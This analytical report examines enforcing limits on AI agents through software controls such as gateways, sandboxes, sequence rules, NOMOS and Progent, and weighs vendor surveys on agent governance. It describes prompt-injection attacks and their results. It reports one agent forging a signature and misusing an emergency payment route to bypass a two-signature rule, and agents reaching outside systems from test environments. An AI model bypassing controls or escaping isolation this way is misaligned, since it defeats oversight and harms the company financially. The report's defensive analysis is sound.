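With an enforced control, this calculation no longer depends on the model's decision, however many actions the agent requests. The remaining risk is that the rule is missing, is wrong or can be bypassed.

A faulty rule enforced in code can do more damage than an unreliable model, because it lets through every action of the kind it overlooks. But the fault is easier to find and fix. The rule gives the same answer to the same request each time, so one test can reveal the gap and one correction can close it for all later runs. Repeated tests of a model only improve the estimate of how often it fails.

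*EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of company agents, gives an example of a missing rule. Agents could approve payments of up to $20 themselves, and their company had a spending cap of $40 per quarter. Spending exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, and in 47 of those it did so through payments that were each permitted. A limit on the running total could prevent this, but a limit on single payments can't, because three payments of $20 already exceed the cap. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar gap in ordinary access control. An agent may have permission to read a confidential database and to send email, and the harm comes from doing one after the other.

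In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent bypassed a payment control. A research grant payment needed two signatures and had one, so the payment tool rejected it. The agent then tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, and the tool rejected that too. After a second reminder to finish, the agent paid through an emergency option meant for resending payments that a bank had returned. It had noted this restriction, but the restriction existed only in a document, and the tool accepted any stated reason. The company in this scenario had enforced its two-signature rule on the main route but relied on the agent to use the emergency route properly.

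An agent that can run code could act in ways that nobody planned, such as writing its own program to send email instead of using the email tool that the company checks. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat complete interception of an agent's actions as an assumption about how a company has built its system, and the company still has to verify it.

### Objections

Software cannot decide what an organisation should allow. Kaptein and colleagues accept this. In their formal version of the problem, an organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit, B. Blocking every task would satisfy the limit but produce no work, so somebody has to choose B and decide what counts as a violation. The handbook's dismissal rule is a simpler case. Software could enforce it easily, but only because someone had already decided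 which two people could authorise a dismissal. This objection shows that enforced controls depend on written policy, but not that written policy is enough without them.

The objection that software cannot recognise an agent's purpose is harder to answer. For example, OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew a subscription. If the company allows payments of up to $500 to approved vendors and the renewal costs $300, every check passes and the company has a new contract.

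OpenAI's answer is to tie the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for any new commitment. The company needs a condition that software can check in place of the purpose, such as a rule that every payment could be required to match an approved purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the software would refuse it and refer it to a manager. The rule would also delay a genuine invoice if somebody had forgotten the purchase order.

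This works, but it sends the difficult cases back to people. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a large amount of information under time pressure may approve whatever arrives. A company can reduce this risk by sending only unusual cases for review, but it then has to define "unusual" in its rules.

A written rule may not contain an agent, because the agent may lack the facts it needs to apply the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look valid and have the user's approval but break a company policy because of information hidden from the agent. Software with access to the company's records could catch some of these violations, but better instructions could do so only if they also supplied the missing facts.

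Other rules require an agent to do something, and a block cannot make it act. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, give the example of a customer service agent that may have to look up records and get the customer's explicit confirmation before making a change. Software can refuse the change until those steps are complete, but if the agent never completes them, the customer gets no help. In their later *PolicyGuide* (2026), a second model follows the required workflow and gives the agent its next step. With this guidance, the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. That is a worthwhile gain in service quality, but the agent still failed at least once on 38% of tasks, which is far too often for a safeguard against serious harm.

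OpenAI acknowledges that the controls it recommends can push staff towards tools with less oversight if they make legitimate work difficult. A developer who cannot get a package approved might run an unapproved agent on a personal account, where none of the company's limits apply. OpenAI recommends telling users which limit stopped them and what would justify an exception, and relaxing limits as evidence of safe operation builds up. Docker argues that firm boundaries reduce friction, because an agent confined to a safe environment doesn't need approval for every step. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither company reports how many people turn to other tools or return to the approved ones.

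Better training has also reduced the problem that enforcement is meant to solve. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a selected set of attacks made most models break nearly every tested policy within ten attempts. A year later, Anthropic reported that attacks in coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. In browser tasks, the rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with the company's strongest safeguards. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that last result.

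The zero can't be credited to training alone, because the safeguards include a filter that flags malicious text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, both of which operate outside the model. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, so its better resistance to attackers did not make it more obedient in general. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Still, a tenfold drop in the rate of bad actions is useful, particularly where a company has no enforceable rule.

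### Which harms need an enforced limit

Whether a small failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Ten badly formatted reports in 10,000 are a nuisance, and a prompt instruction is an adequate safeguard. Ten unauthorised payments could be serious, and a single deletion of a customer database could be ruinous. OpenAI suggests enforced limits on changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant external or financial actions. The evidence supports that advice most strongly for harms that nobody can reverse, that an outsider could trigger with a piece of text, or that an agent could repeat many times before anyone noticed. Disclosing private data often meets all three conditions.

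Companies still need written policy to decide where those limits go, who may grant exceptions and who is accountable for the result. It also covers duties and judgements that software cannot check. For the invoice agent, the payment system should refuse any payment without a matching purchase order. The company's written policy should name who may sign contracts, and the agent's prompt should tell it to report a subscription that is about to expire. If the agent ignores the prompt, the subscription may expire, but the company will not have signed anything.

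## How limits on an agent are enforced in software

OpenAI's coding agent may propose a fix for a bug but may not merge it. To enforce this limit, software outside the model has to check the agent's requests before they take effect. Security engineers call such software a reference monitor, a term that goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the study's three requirements to agents: the monitor must check every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. In practice, several pieces of software share this job because none can establish on its own that an action is safe.

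### From credential to revocation

Text planted in the repository could make the coding agent try to put its change directly into the main branch. The table lists the controls that might apply to this request. A log only records what happened, and revocation usually comes after someone notices a problem.

| Control | What goes in | Decision | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and credential | The developer, the agent's runtime and the task | Which resources and actions the task needs | A short-lived credential, or none |
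| Tool gateway | A tool call with its credential | Whether this agent may use this operation | A call to evaluate, or an error |
| Rule evaluation | The agent, the action, its details and sometimes earlier steps | Whether a rule forbids the action or requires approval | Allow, block or refer to a person |
| Human approval | The proposed effect, the resource and the destination | Whether a person accepts this action | A time-limited permission, or a refusal |
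| Sandbox | A command or program | Which files and processes it may use | A result, or a denied operation |
| Egress control | An outside address | Whether the address is on the approved list | A connection, or a refusal |
| Affected resource | The request that reaches the repository | Whether the repository's own rules allow it | A changed system, or a refusal |
| Log | Requests, decisions and results | Whether the pattern calls for a response | A record, and perhaps an alert |
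| Revocation | A task or credential to withdraw | Which sessions and delegated work depend on it | Stopped work and invalid credentials |

If the agent used the developer's login, its merge would look the same as the developer's in the repository. OpenAI therefore recommends a separate identity that combines a record of the agent's software, its runtime, the task and often the session. A credential limited to the bug fix does not permit merging, so the repository rejects the request. This control fails when the credential permits more than the task requires. A credential manager can also keep keys out of the model's input, so the model cannot disclose them.

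The tool gateway checks the specific operation an agent requests, because an agent that may search a service should not automatically be able to change it. Industry and government leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked detailed permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities. A gateway that approved a connector by name when the connector could only read may let through a write operation that the supplier adds in a later update. OpenAI advises blocking new operations until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

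Even a very short rule, such as one against merging, needs software to evaluate it. If that software is unavailable, the organisation must either block all its agents, which is called failing closed, or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulations require guarantees, although it means that one outage stops every agent. They also distinguish checks made before an action from checks of the log afterwards, which can detect a violation but not prevent it. Some outside agent services provide only the log, so a company using them can check actions only afterwards.

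If the rules require the developer to approve the merge, the request should show what would change and where. A request that shows only "use repository tool" encourages the developer to approve out of habit. An approval can also cover more than the developer intended. To address this, the enforcement software in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) limits each confirmation to one attempt, so retrying a failed change requires a new confirmation.

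The agent might instead run a shell command that pushes its change directly to the main branch. The gateway detects only a request to run a command. A sandbox limits the files and processes that the command can use, but if a developer's saved key is inside the sandbox, the command can use it to act with the developer's authority. Kaptein and colleagues note that when software treats a whole script as one step, it can't detect a forbidden action inside the script.

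The egress control probably allows this connection, since the agent needs to reach the repository to propose its fix. The control would stop the agent from sending code to an unknown address, but not from sending private code to a public project on the same approved site.

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For a merge, the closest point is the repository, where one rule blocks the merge whether the request came through the tool or the shell. The rule is of little use if the agent holds an administrator's key and can switch it off.

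OpenAI wants the log to link the person who started the task to the agent, the action, any approval and the result, so that investigators can tell a blocked attempt from a completed change. Logs can fail by recording too little or by copying the sensitive data that the other controls protect.

After staff stop an agent, another service may still hold a valid token, and revoking the agent's credential may not stop work already under way. Responders need to do both and then check that delegated work has stopped, which is why OpenAI recommends practising these steps before giving agents broad autonomy.

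### One sentence turned into a rule

Corners, the company where Yu, Kim and Choi work, built NOMOS to turn written policies into rules for tool calls. A language model proposes the rules, and conventional software checks them and later enforces them without calling a model. One of the team's tests used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that comes with its own policies. The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", which became this rule:

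```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       FORBIDDEN
tool:       update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
```

When an agent tries to use the tool, NOMOS looks up the booking and refuses the call if the cabin is basic economy. But agents also use this tool to upgrade a passenger's cabin, which another clause of the policy permits if the flights stay the same. The rule blocks these upgrades too, because it checks the cabin but not the requested change.

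Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded conversations in which an unrestricted agent had completed the task. This rule would have refused 15 calls, all of which changed only the cabin. Four of the refusals were plainly wrong. A language model used as a judge flagged the other 11 calls, but mostly because of prices and payment methods, which the rule does not check. A better rule would compare the requested flights with those already booked.

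Translating a policy into code also forces programmers to settle questions that staff applying the written version could leave open for years. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers two changes that the agent announced together. If each change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the changes made by the unrestricted agent broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation covers the batch.

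In NOMOS, a FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while a condition holds, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks it until a condition holds. If the software cannot tell whether the condition holds, a FORBIDDEN rule lets the call through, while a PRECONDITION rule stops it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

Some proposed rules could not work at all. The language model turned a clause about authenticating customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so every tool would have stayed blocked. Structural defects of this kind affected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

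A rule can pass such checks and still reverse the meaning of the policy sentence it came from. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, and in a replay of successful conversations it refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. As a similar precaution, Kaptein and colleagues recommend running any new rule for a while in a mode that records what it would have blocked.

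Other policy sentences produce no rule. NOMOS proposed rules from 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. Unless somebody compares the rules with the document, staff may assume that software enforces a clause that has no rule.

### Judging the sequence of actions

Access control can permit a database read and an outside email separately, yet miss the disclosure that results from doing both. To catch it, the software must judge the email in the light of what the agent did before. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy j as a function:

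πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, Pᵢ is the path of steps it has completed, and s\* is the action it proposes next. Σ is information shared across the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

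Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path. If τ\* is the type of the proposed action, then

π_access = 0 if τ\* ∈ Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise

A rule against disclosure uses the path. Let σ_max be the highest sensitivity of any data that the agent has read, and σ_ceiling the top of the scale:

π_disclosure = σ_max / σ_ceiling if s\* sends data outside, and 0 otherwise

On a scale from 0 to 5, with customer records rated 4, the two rules give these results:

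| Proposed action | Access control | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email before reading the database | 0 | 0 |
| Read the database | 0 | 0 |
| Send the same email after reading it | 0 | 0.8 |

The organisation decides which scores allow an action, pause it for approval or block it. For most rules, the software can store a few values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

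This rule scores an email by what the agent has read, whatever the email contains, so a lunch invitation sent after the database read would also score 0.8. The rule can also miss a disclosure if the agent saves the records during one task and emails them during another for which the software has started a new count. When several agents are involved, the shared record Σ can help, for example by stopping an agent on a bank's advisory side from passing details of a pending deal to an agent on the trading side.

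Narisetty and colleagues describe a sequence rule that protects against tampering instead of disclosure. Under Biba's 1977 integrity model, a program that reads untrusted data can no longer authorise actions that need a higher level of trust. The coding agent could therefore still propose changes after reading text from outsiders, but could not merge them. The rule is difficult to apply to jobs such as reading an email and adding the meeting it proposes to a calendar, because untrusted text has to cause the action. Existing systems ask the user to approve these cases, which risks consent fatigue.

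Whoever writes sequence rules also has to anticipate which combinations of actions to restrict. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker already had complete control of the model. It attributes four of the cases it analyses to a pair of actions missing from the policy.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results:

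vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent, so two policies that react to the same database read count it twice. Kyvvu's own software currently treats the scores as severity ratings, not probabilities, for lack of data on actual violations. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most rules that organisations need have yes-or-no answers, and those rules avoid these problems.

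### Attack success and task completion

Most experiments on enforced defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text planted to redirect them. Its four settings are banking, a Slack workplace chat, travel, and a workspace with email, files and a calendar. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS in all four with Gemma 4 26B, an open model.

| Setting | Successful attacks, without → with NOMOS | Tasks completed when nobody attacks, without → with NOMOS |
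|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The rule that stops the attacks also causes the fall in completed Slack tasks. NOMOS stops the agent from writing to any person, channel or address that the user has not named, but many Slack tasks require the agent to find these by reading messages. In the banking setting, NOMOS blocked a genuine bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which is also where an attacker would put a false one. Four of the five successful travel attacks made the agent recommend a particular hotel, which NOMOS could not block because the recommendation needed no tool call.

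The banking result of zero successful attacks excludes some harmful payments. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent a payment the attacker had requested to someone already in the customer's payment history, which the rules allow. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the customers $41,250. AgentDojo doesn't count these as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker.

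AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected harmless tasks, and designed parts of the software with the other three settings in mind. The τ²-bench results are better evidence because they did not write that benchmark's policies. The share of changes that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline agents and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail agents. The share of tasks completed on a single attempt went from 39.2% to 47.6% for airline agents and from 52.4% to 50.2% for retail agents, and neither difference is statistically significant. Airline agents passed more consistently over two to four attempts, probably because a forbidden change spoils the booking, while blocking the change gives the agent another chance to get it right.

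The rules took about three microseconds per decision, and an average airline conversation lasted 21.3 seconds with NOMOS and 20.1 without it. When a second language model judged each change instead, conversations took 37.1 seconds and completion was about the same.

*Progent* (2025) instead has a language model write new rules for each task from the user's request, and software then enforces them. Three tests gave different estimates of how large this approach's drawbacks are.

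| Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without → with Progent | Tasks completed, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's developers | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking only | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5%, no attack |
| Narisetty and colleagues, three settings | Qwen2.5 7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |

All three found a large reduction in attacks, but the share of tasks completed fell by about 3 points in the developers' test and 17 to 18 in the others. The tests used different tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the model acting as the agent also wrote the rules, and smaller models may have written worse ones. Narisetty and colleagues also counted about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the banking test, most of the attacks that got through exploited requests such as paying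 a bill "like last month". These requests do not name the recipient, so Progent cannot restrict the payment to a particular account.

Defences that leave the decision to a model tend to stop fewer attacks. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, repeating the user's request to the agent did not reduce the number of tasks it completed, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small language model scored each tool call and software blocked the calls with high scores. This reduced successful attacks only from 45 to 30 in 949 runs. Filters that look for malicious text can also prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that one such filter cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion rate on these tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

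Attackers who know the defence are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks, later failed against adaptive ones, usually more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on the model or on detecting malicious text. The researchers then tried to get the model that writes Progent's rules to permit the attack. This succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The result is mildly encouraging, but disguising the attack may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. The researchers, whose company builds security tools for agents, also tried only one kind of adaptive attack, on a weak model.

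*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against more persistent attackers, with over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Only application code that checked the model's answers prevented every leak, over 15,000 attempts. This supports putting the check outside the model, although a program can recognise a known secret more easily than an unauthorised payment.

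With newer models, the benefit can be too small to measure on these benchmarks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with two current models in 20 banking runs per condition. No attack succeeded even without the gateway. With the gateway, completion of harmless tasks fell from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The models still requested seven actions that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them all. Twenty runs are far too few to show that a model will never complete such an action, so a company has to weigh the disruption to legitimate work against the risk of a rare but successful attack.

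How much a defence reduces task completion also depends on how predictable the work is. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Yu and colleagues' summary of its main result. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks, it completed none, according to a later version of *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to agents often stopping to ask the user for confirmation, which counts against them. A company with someone available to answer would complete more of these tasks, but answering would take up that person's time.

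### Testing whether the limit is there

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments that were misconfigured or that staff had believed were isolated. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo cannot reveal this kind of failure because every action in them is a simulated tool call and there is no real network for the agent to reach. A company's rules for tool calls may work perfectly while its network settings still let an agent reach outside systems another way.

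These incidents show that an organisation can be wrong about which limits are in force, though not that instructions would have contained the agents better. Until somebody has tried to get out of an environment, the only evidence that it is isolated is a diagram or a configuration file. In its guide, OpenAI therefore tells companies to test each boundary with malicious text, changed tools and deliberate attempts to get round it.

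For the coding agent, a tester would use the agent's own credential to attempt a merge, first through the repository tool and then from the shell. The tester would also try to contact an address not on the approved list from inside the sandbox, then revoke the credential mid-task and check whether the repository refuses the next request. Each attempt should fail at the expected point and appear in the log.

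A passed test applies only to the configuration tested. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's approved definition and comparing it at the start of every task, which would reveal a changed prompt or a new tool. This check would not reveal a new network route around the sandbox, so the company would have to repeat the connection test after network changes too.

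## What surveys show about stated policy and enforced control

Companies rarely publish the results of such tests. Most of the evidence on how they control their agents comes from surveys in which managers describe their own organisations, and security vendors paid for most of those surveys.

### Confidence and access

In August 2026, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) published *Agents Without Guardrails*, a survey of 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America. The sponsor, Cequence Security, sells software that checks what agents are allowed to do.

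In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. Most of the others relied on periodic policy reviews (37.6%) or standing permissions (21.3%).

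Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports in its headline that 94% of organisations were confident and 33% had least privilege. At least 61% (94 − 33) were therefore confident without it, but many of those were only "somewhat" confident, which leaves room for doubt. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* puts the "very confident" at 48.5%. The same subtraction shows a clear contradiction, being very confident without least privilege, at a minimum of about 16% of organisations, though the true share could be higher.

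EMA's question about identity is more useful because its answer options separate having a rule from enforcing it. Of the organisations surveyed, 54.5% required a separate identity for every agent and enforced the requirement, while another 32.2% required it but did not enforce it consistently. Therefore, 37% of the organisations with this rule (32.2 / 86.7) reported that they did not fully enforce it.

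The Cloud Security Alliance found similar habits in a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 57% had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately limited, but 43% said agents used shared or generic service accounts, and only 36% gave agents their own identities. Respondents could choose several answers, since one company may handle different agents differently.

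### What the 65% counts

EMA's most quoted result is that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. This figure combines the 29.2% of respondents who reported a measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, with the 35.6% who reported a near miss caught before it did material harm. Another 1% were unsure, and the rest knew of no such action.

Press accounts disagree about these figures. IT Brew treats the 29.2% as a share of the affected organisations, which would be only 19% of the whole sample. That can't be right, because TechInformed's breakdown would then leave about a tenth of the respondents without an answer. The version of the press release in Global Security Mag gives the 65% first and then says "another 36%" caught a near miss, which could lead readers to add the two figures, but the total would be 101%.

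More than half of the 65% are therefore near misses. Some may be cases where a control worked, such as a repository that blocked an agent's merge, but they count towards the same total as a leak of customer data.

### How many organisations have a policy

Delinea, which sells identity security software, reported in October 2026 that 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on the data that AI tools and agents could access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) adds that about 51% of organisations checked access against policy in real time. Fewer than one in five had detected their most recent case of out-of-scope access as it happened, and 42% had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. Of the employees Delinea also surveyed, 76% had bypassed the approval process for using AI tools on work systems.

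When almost every organisation has a policy, having one cannot explain why some control their agents better than others. Delinea also reports that 57% of respondents said their policies were documented and enforced well enough for them to understand what data AI tools could access. This figure is hard to interpret because the wording combines documentation, enforcement and understanding, so a company with excellent written policies and no enforcement could reasonably answer either way.

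Other surveys found far fewer organisations with policies. In 2025, SailPoint, another identity security company, found that 44% of organisations had policies to secure their agents and 53% were developing them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025). In April 2026, half the respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey had at least partly documented governance policies. A general rule about AI and company data might satisfy Delinea's question without mentioning how to secure an agent, so these figures do not show that policies became almost universal within six months.

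### Visibility and permitted actions

Illumio, whose software restricts connections between computer systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. A company may know which databases an agent can reach without recording each query, and it would need those records to investigate a leak.

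Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, alongside outside containment and human oversight. A model may fail to follow some of these guardrails. The ranking doesn't show how many organisations use each control, because a company with a strict list of permitted actions could still name two other controls, or count the list as part of its outside containment.

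Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, says companies plan to tighten a new agent's permissions later but seldom do, because it is hard to define what the agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt useful work. The NOMOS experiments make this explanation plausible, since the rule that stopped every attack in the Slack setting also stopped most of the legitimate tasks.

Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, commissioned a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). In it, 66% of organisations reported having clear guardrails that defined agents' boundaries. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, when an agent exceeded its scope, 38% of respondents required human approval, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically. The share with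 an enforced limit could be from 11% to 49%, depending on how many of the 38% use software that holds the action until a person approves it.

### Observe, enforce and isolate

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, sorts controls over agents into three stages and suggests a test for each. At the observe stage, a company records what its agents do. It can test this by planting a unique marker in a document and checking whether its monitoring detects an agent sending the marker outside the company. At the enforce stage, permissions and approval rules stop forbidden actions. The company can register a test tool with malicious instructions in its description, then check that software blocks the resulting call. At the isolate stage, a sandbox limits the damage if the other controls fail. The company can have a sandboxed agent start a second agent, then check that the second agent has no permissions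 until a person grants them.

VentureBeat accepts that the observe stage may be enough for an agent that only summarises text and has no tools or write access. It argues that companies too often stop there with more powerful agents. In April 2026 it called monitoring without enforcement, and enforcement without isolation, the most common security architecture in production.

The survey behind that claim had only 108 respondents in three waves (38 in January, 50 in February and 20 in March), and over half worked in technology or software. The results VentureBeat cites are mainly about budgets and priorities, which are weak evidence of a company's actual controls. For example, monitoring rose from 24% of security budgets in February to 45% in March, but the March figure comes from only 20 respondents. VentureBeat also cites a McKinsey survey in which about a third of some 500 organisations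 reached level three or higher in governance. From this, VentureBeat infers that 70% have not completed the move to its own stage three. McKinsey's levels describe responsible use of AI in general, so a company could reach level three without running its agents in a sandbox.

The article also includes three figures from a separate survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and their connections. These are easy to mistake for answers from VentureBeat's 108 respondents. In Gravitee's survey, 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, 88% of respondents reported incidents, and only 21% could see what their agents were doing as they ran. Gravitee's announcement, on CIO Dive (2026), describes the 88% as firms that had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident, so the figure includes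 unconfirmed suspicions.

In VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, from June 2026, 47% of 107 respondents said they observed their agents' activity, 49% enforced limited permissions while agents ran, and 30% isolated their highest-risk agents. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* later put enforcement at about two-thirds and isolation at less than one in five. VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* gives the exact figures as 65% and 18%, and reports that only 8% did both. About one in eight companies that enforced permissions therefore also isolated their high-risk agents, and some companies isolated agents without enforcing permissions. This means companies don't all go through the maturity stages in order.

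The surveys are weak evidence that enforcement rose and isolation fell. Respondents to the June survey selected themselves, and even a random sample of 107 would have a margin of error of about nine points. In June, 35% of companies with up to 1,000 employees isolated high-risk agents, compared with 20% of larger ones, so a later sample with more large companies would show less isolation even if no company had changed its practice. The finding that isolation is less common than enforcement is better supported because it appears in both surveys.

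### How far the gap can be trusted

| Survey | What respondents claimed | A more specific practice |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | 94% at least somewhat confident that agents lack excess access | 32.7% give agents least privilege |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 57% moderately or highly confident that access is appropriately limited | 36% give agents their own identities |
| Delinea | 99.7% have a formal policy on data access | About 51% check access in real time |
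| Illumio | 84% have visibility into AI's access | 49% can audit every action |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 66% have clear guardrails | 11% automatically block out-of-scope actions |
| Gravitee | 82% of executives say policies protect them | 21% can see what agents do as they run |

The gap between stated policy and enforced control runs in the same direction in every survey, even though the samples and questions differ. The size of the gap is much less informative, because each survey compares a broad claim with a more demanding practice, and a company can truthfully report the first without the second. In Gravitee's survey, the executives who trusted the policies may also not be the people who knew about the monitoring.

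Sponsorship affects which comparisons reach the public. Shreyans Mehta, Cequence's chief technology officer, called the gap in EMA's results "the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close". Most of the other sponsors also sell something that would narrow the gap they report. This doesn't make the answers false, but a vendor chooses the questions and has little reason to publicise results showing that customers are already well protected. VentureBeat sells no such product, and its June respondents rated their security tools 4.2 out of 5 although only 30% isolated their riskiest agents. The AI Risk Quadrant, which scores products from public evidence, also found that logging was stronger than the defences that limit harm.

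Respondents may overstate their practice as well as their confidence, since many are responsible for the controls they describe. In VentureBeat's June survey, 32% of respondents, or about 34 organisations, said every agent had its own limited identity. In a later comparison, VentureBeat counted only 22 of them as fully covered, apparently because the other dozen also chose an answer that described shared credentials. Self-ratings used to set priorities are likely to include some overstated answers too.

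### What counts as an incident

Salt Labs, the research arm of security vendor Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals in 2026. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% had confirmed or suspected an agent action in the past year that was not intended, expected or authorised. Only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome, so many of those who reported no such action might have missed one. Across the surveys, the share of organisations with an incident ranges from 18% to 88%.

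| Survey | What counts | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | A confirmed incident | 18% |
| EMA for Cequence | An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | Nearly half |
| Salt Labs | A confirmed or suspected unintended action | 49.8% |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | A confirmed incident or near miss | 54% |
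| EMA for Cequence | An out-of-scope action with impact, or a near miss | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | An incident involving an agent | 65% |
| Illumio | A security issue or warning sign involving AI | About 75% |
| SailPoint, 2025 | An unintended action by an agent | 80% |
| Gravitee | An experienced or suspected security or privacy incident | 88% |

Broader definitions generally give higher figures, but they do not explain all the variation. The Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys five days apart that both asked about incidents. The result was nearly half in the first, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), conducted for Zenity, and 65% in the second, conducted for Token Security.

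### Whether controls reduce incidents

EMA's report says agents exceed their scope because they have more permissions than they need. IT Brew quotes it as calling this gap "the direct mechanism" by which excess access leads to the 65% incident rate. That may be correct, but totals for a whole sample cannot establish it. Establishing it would require at least a comparison between organisations with and without least privilege.

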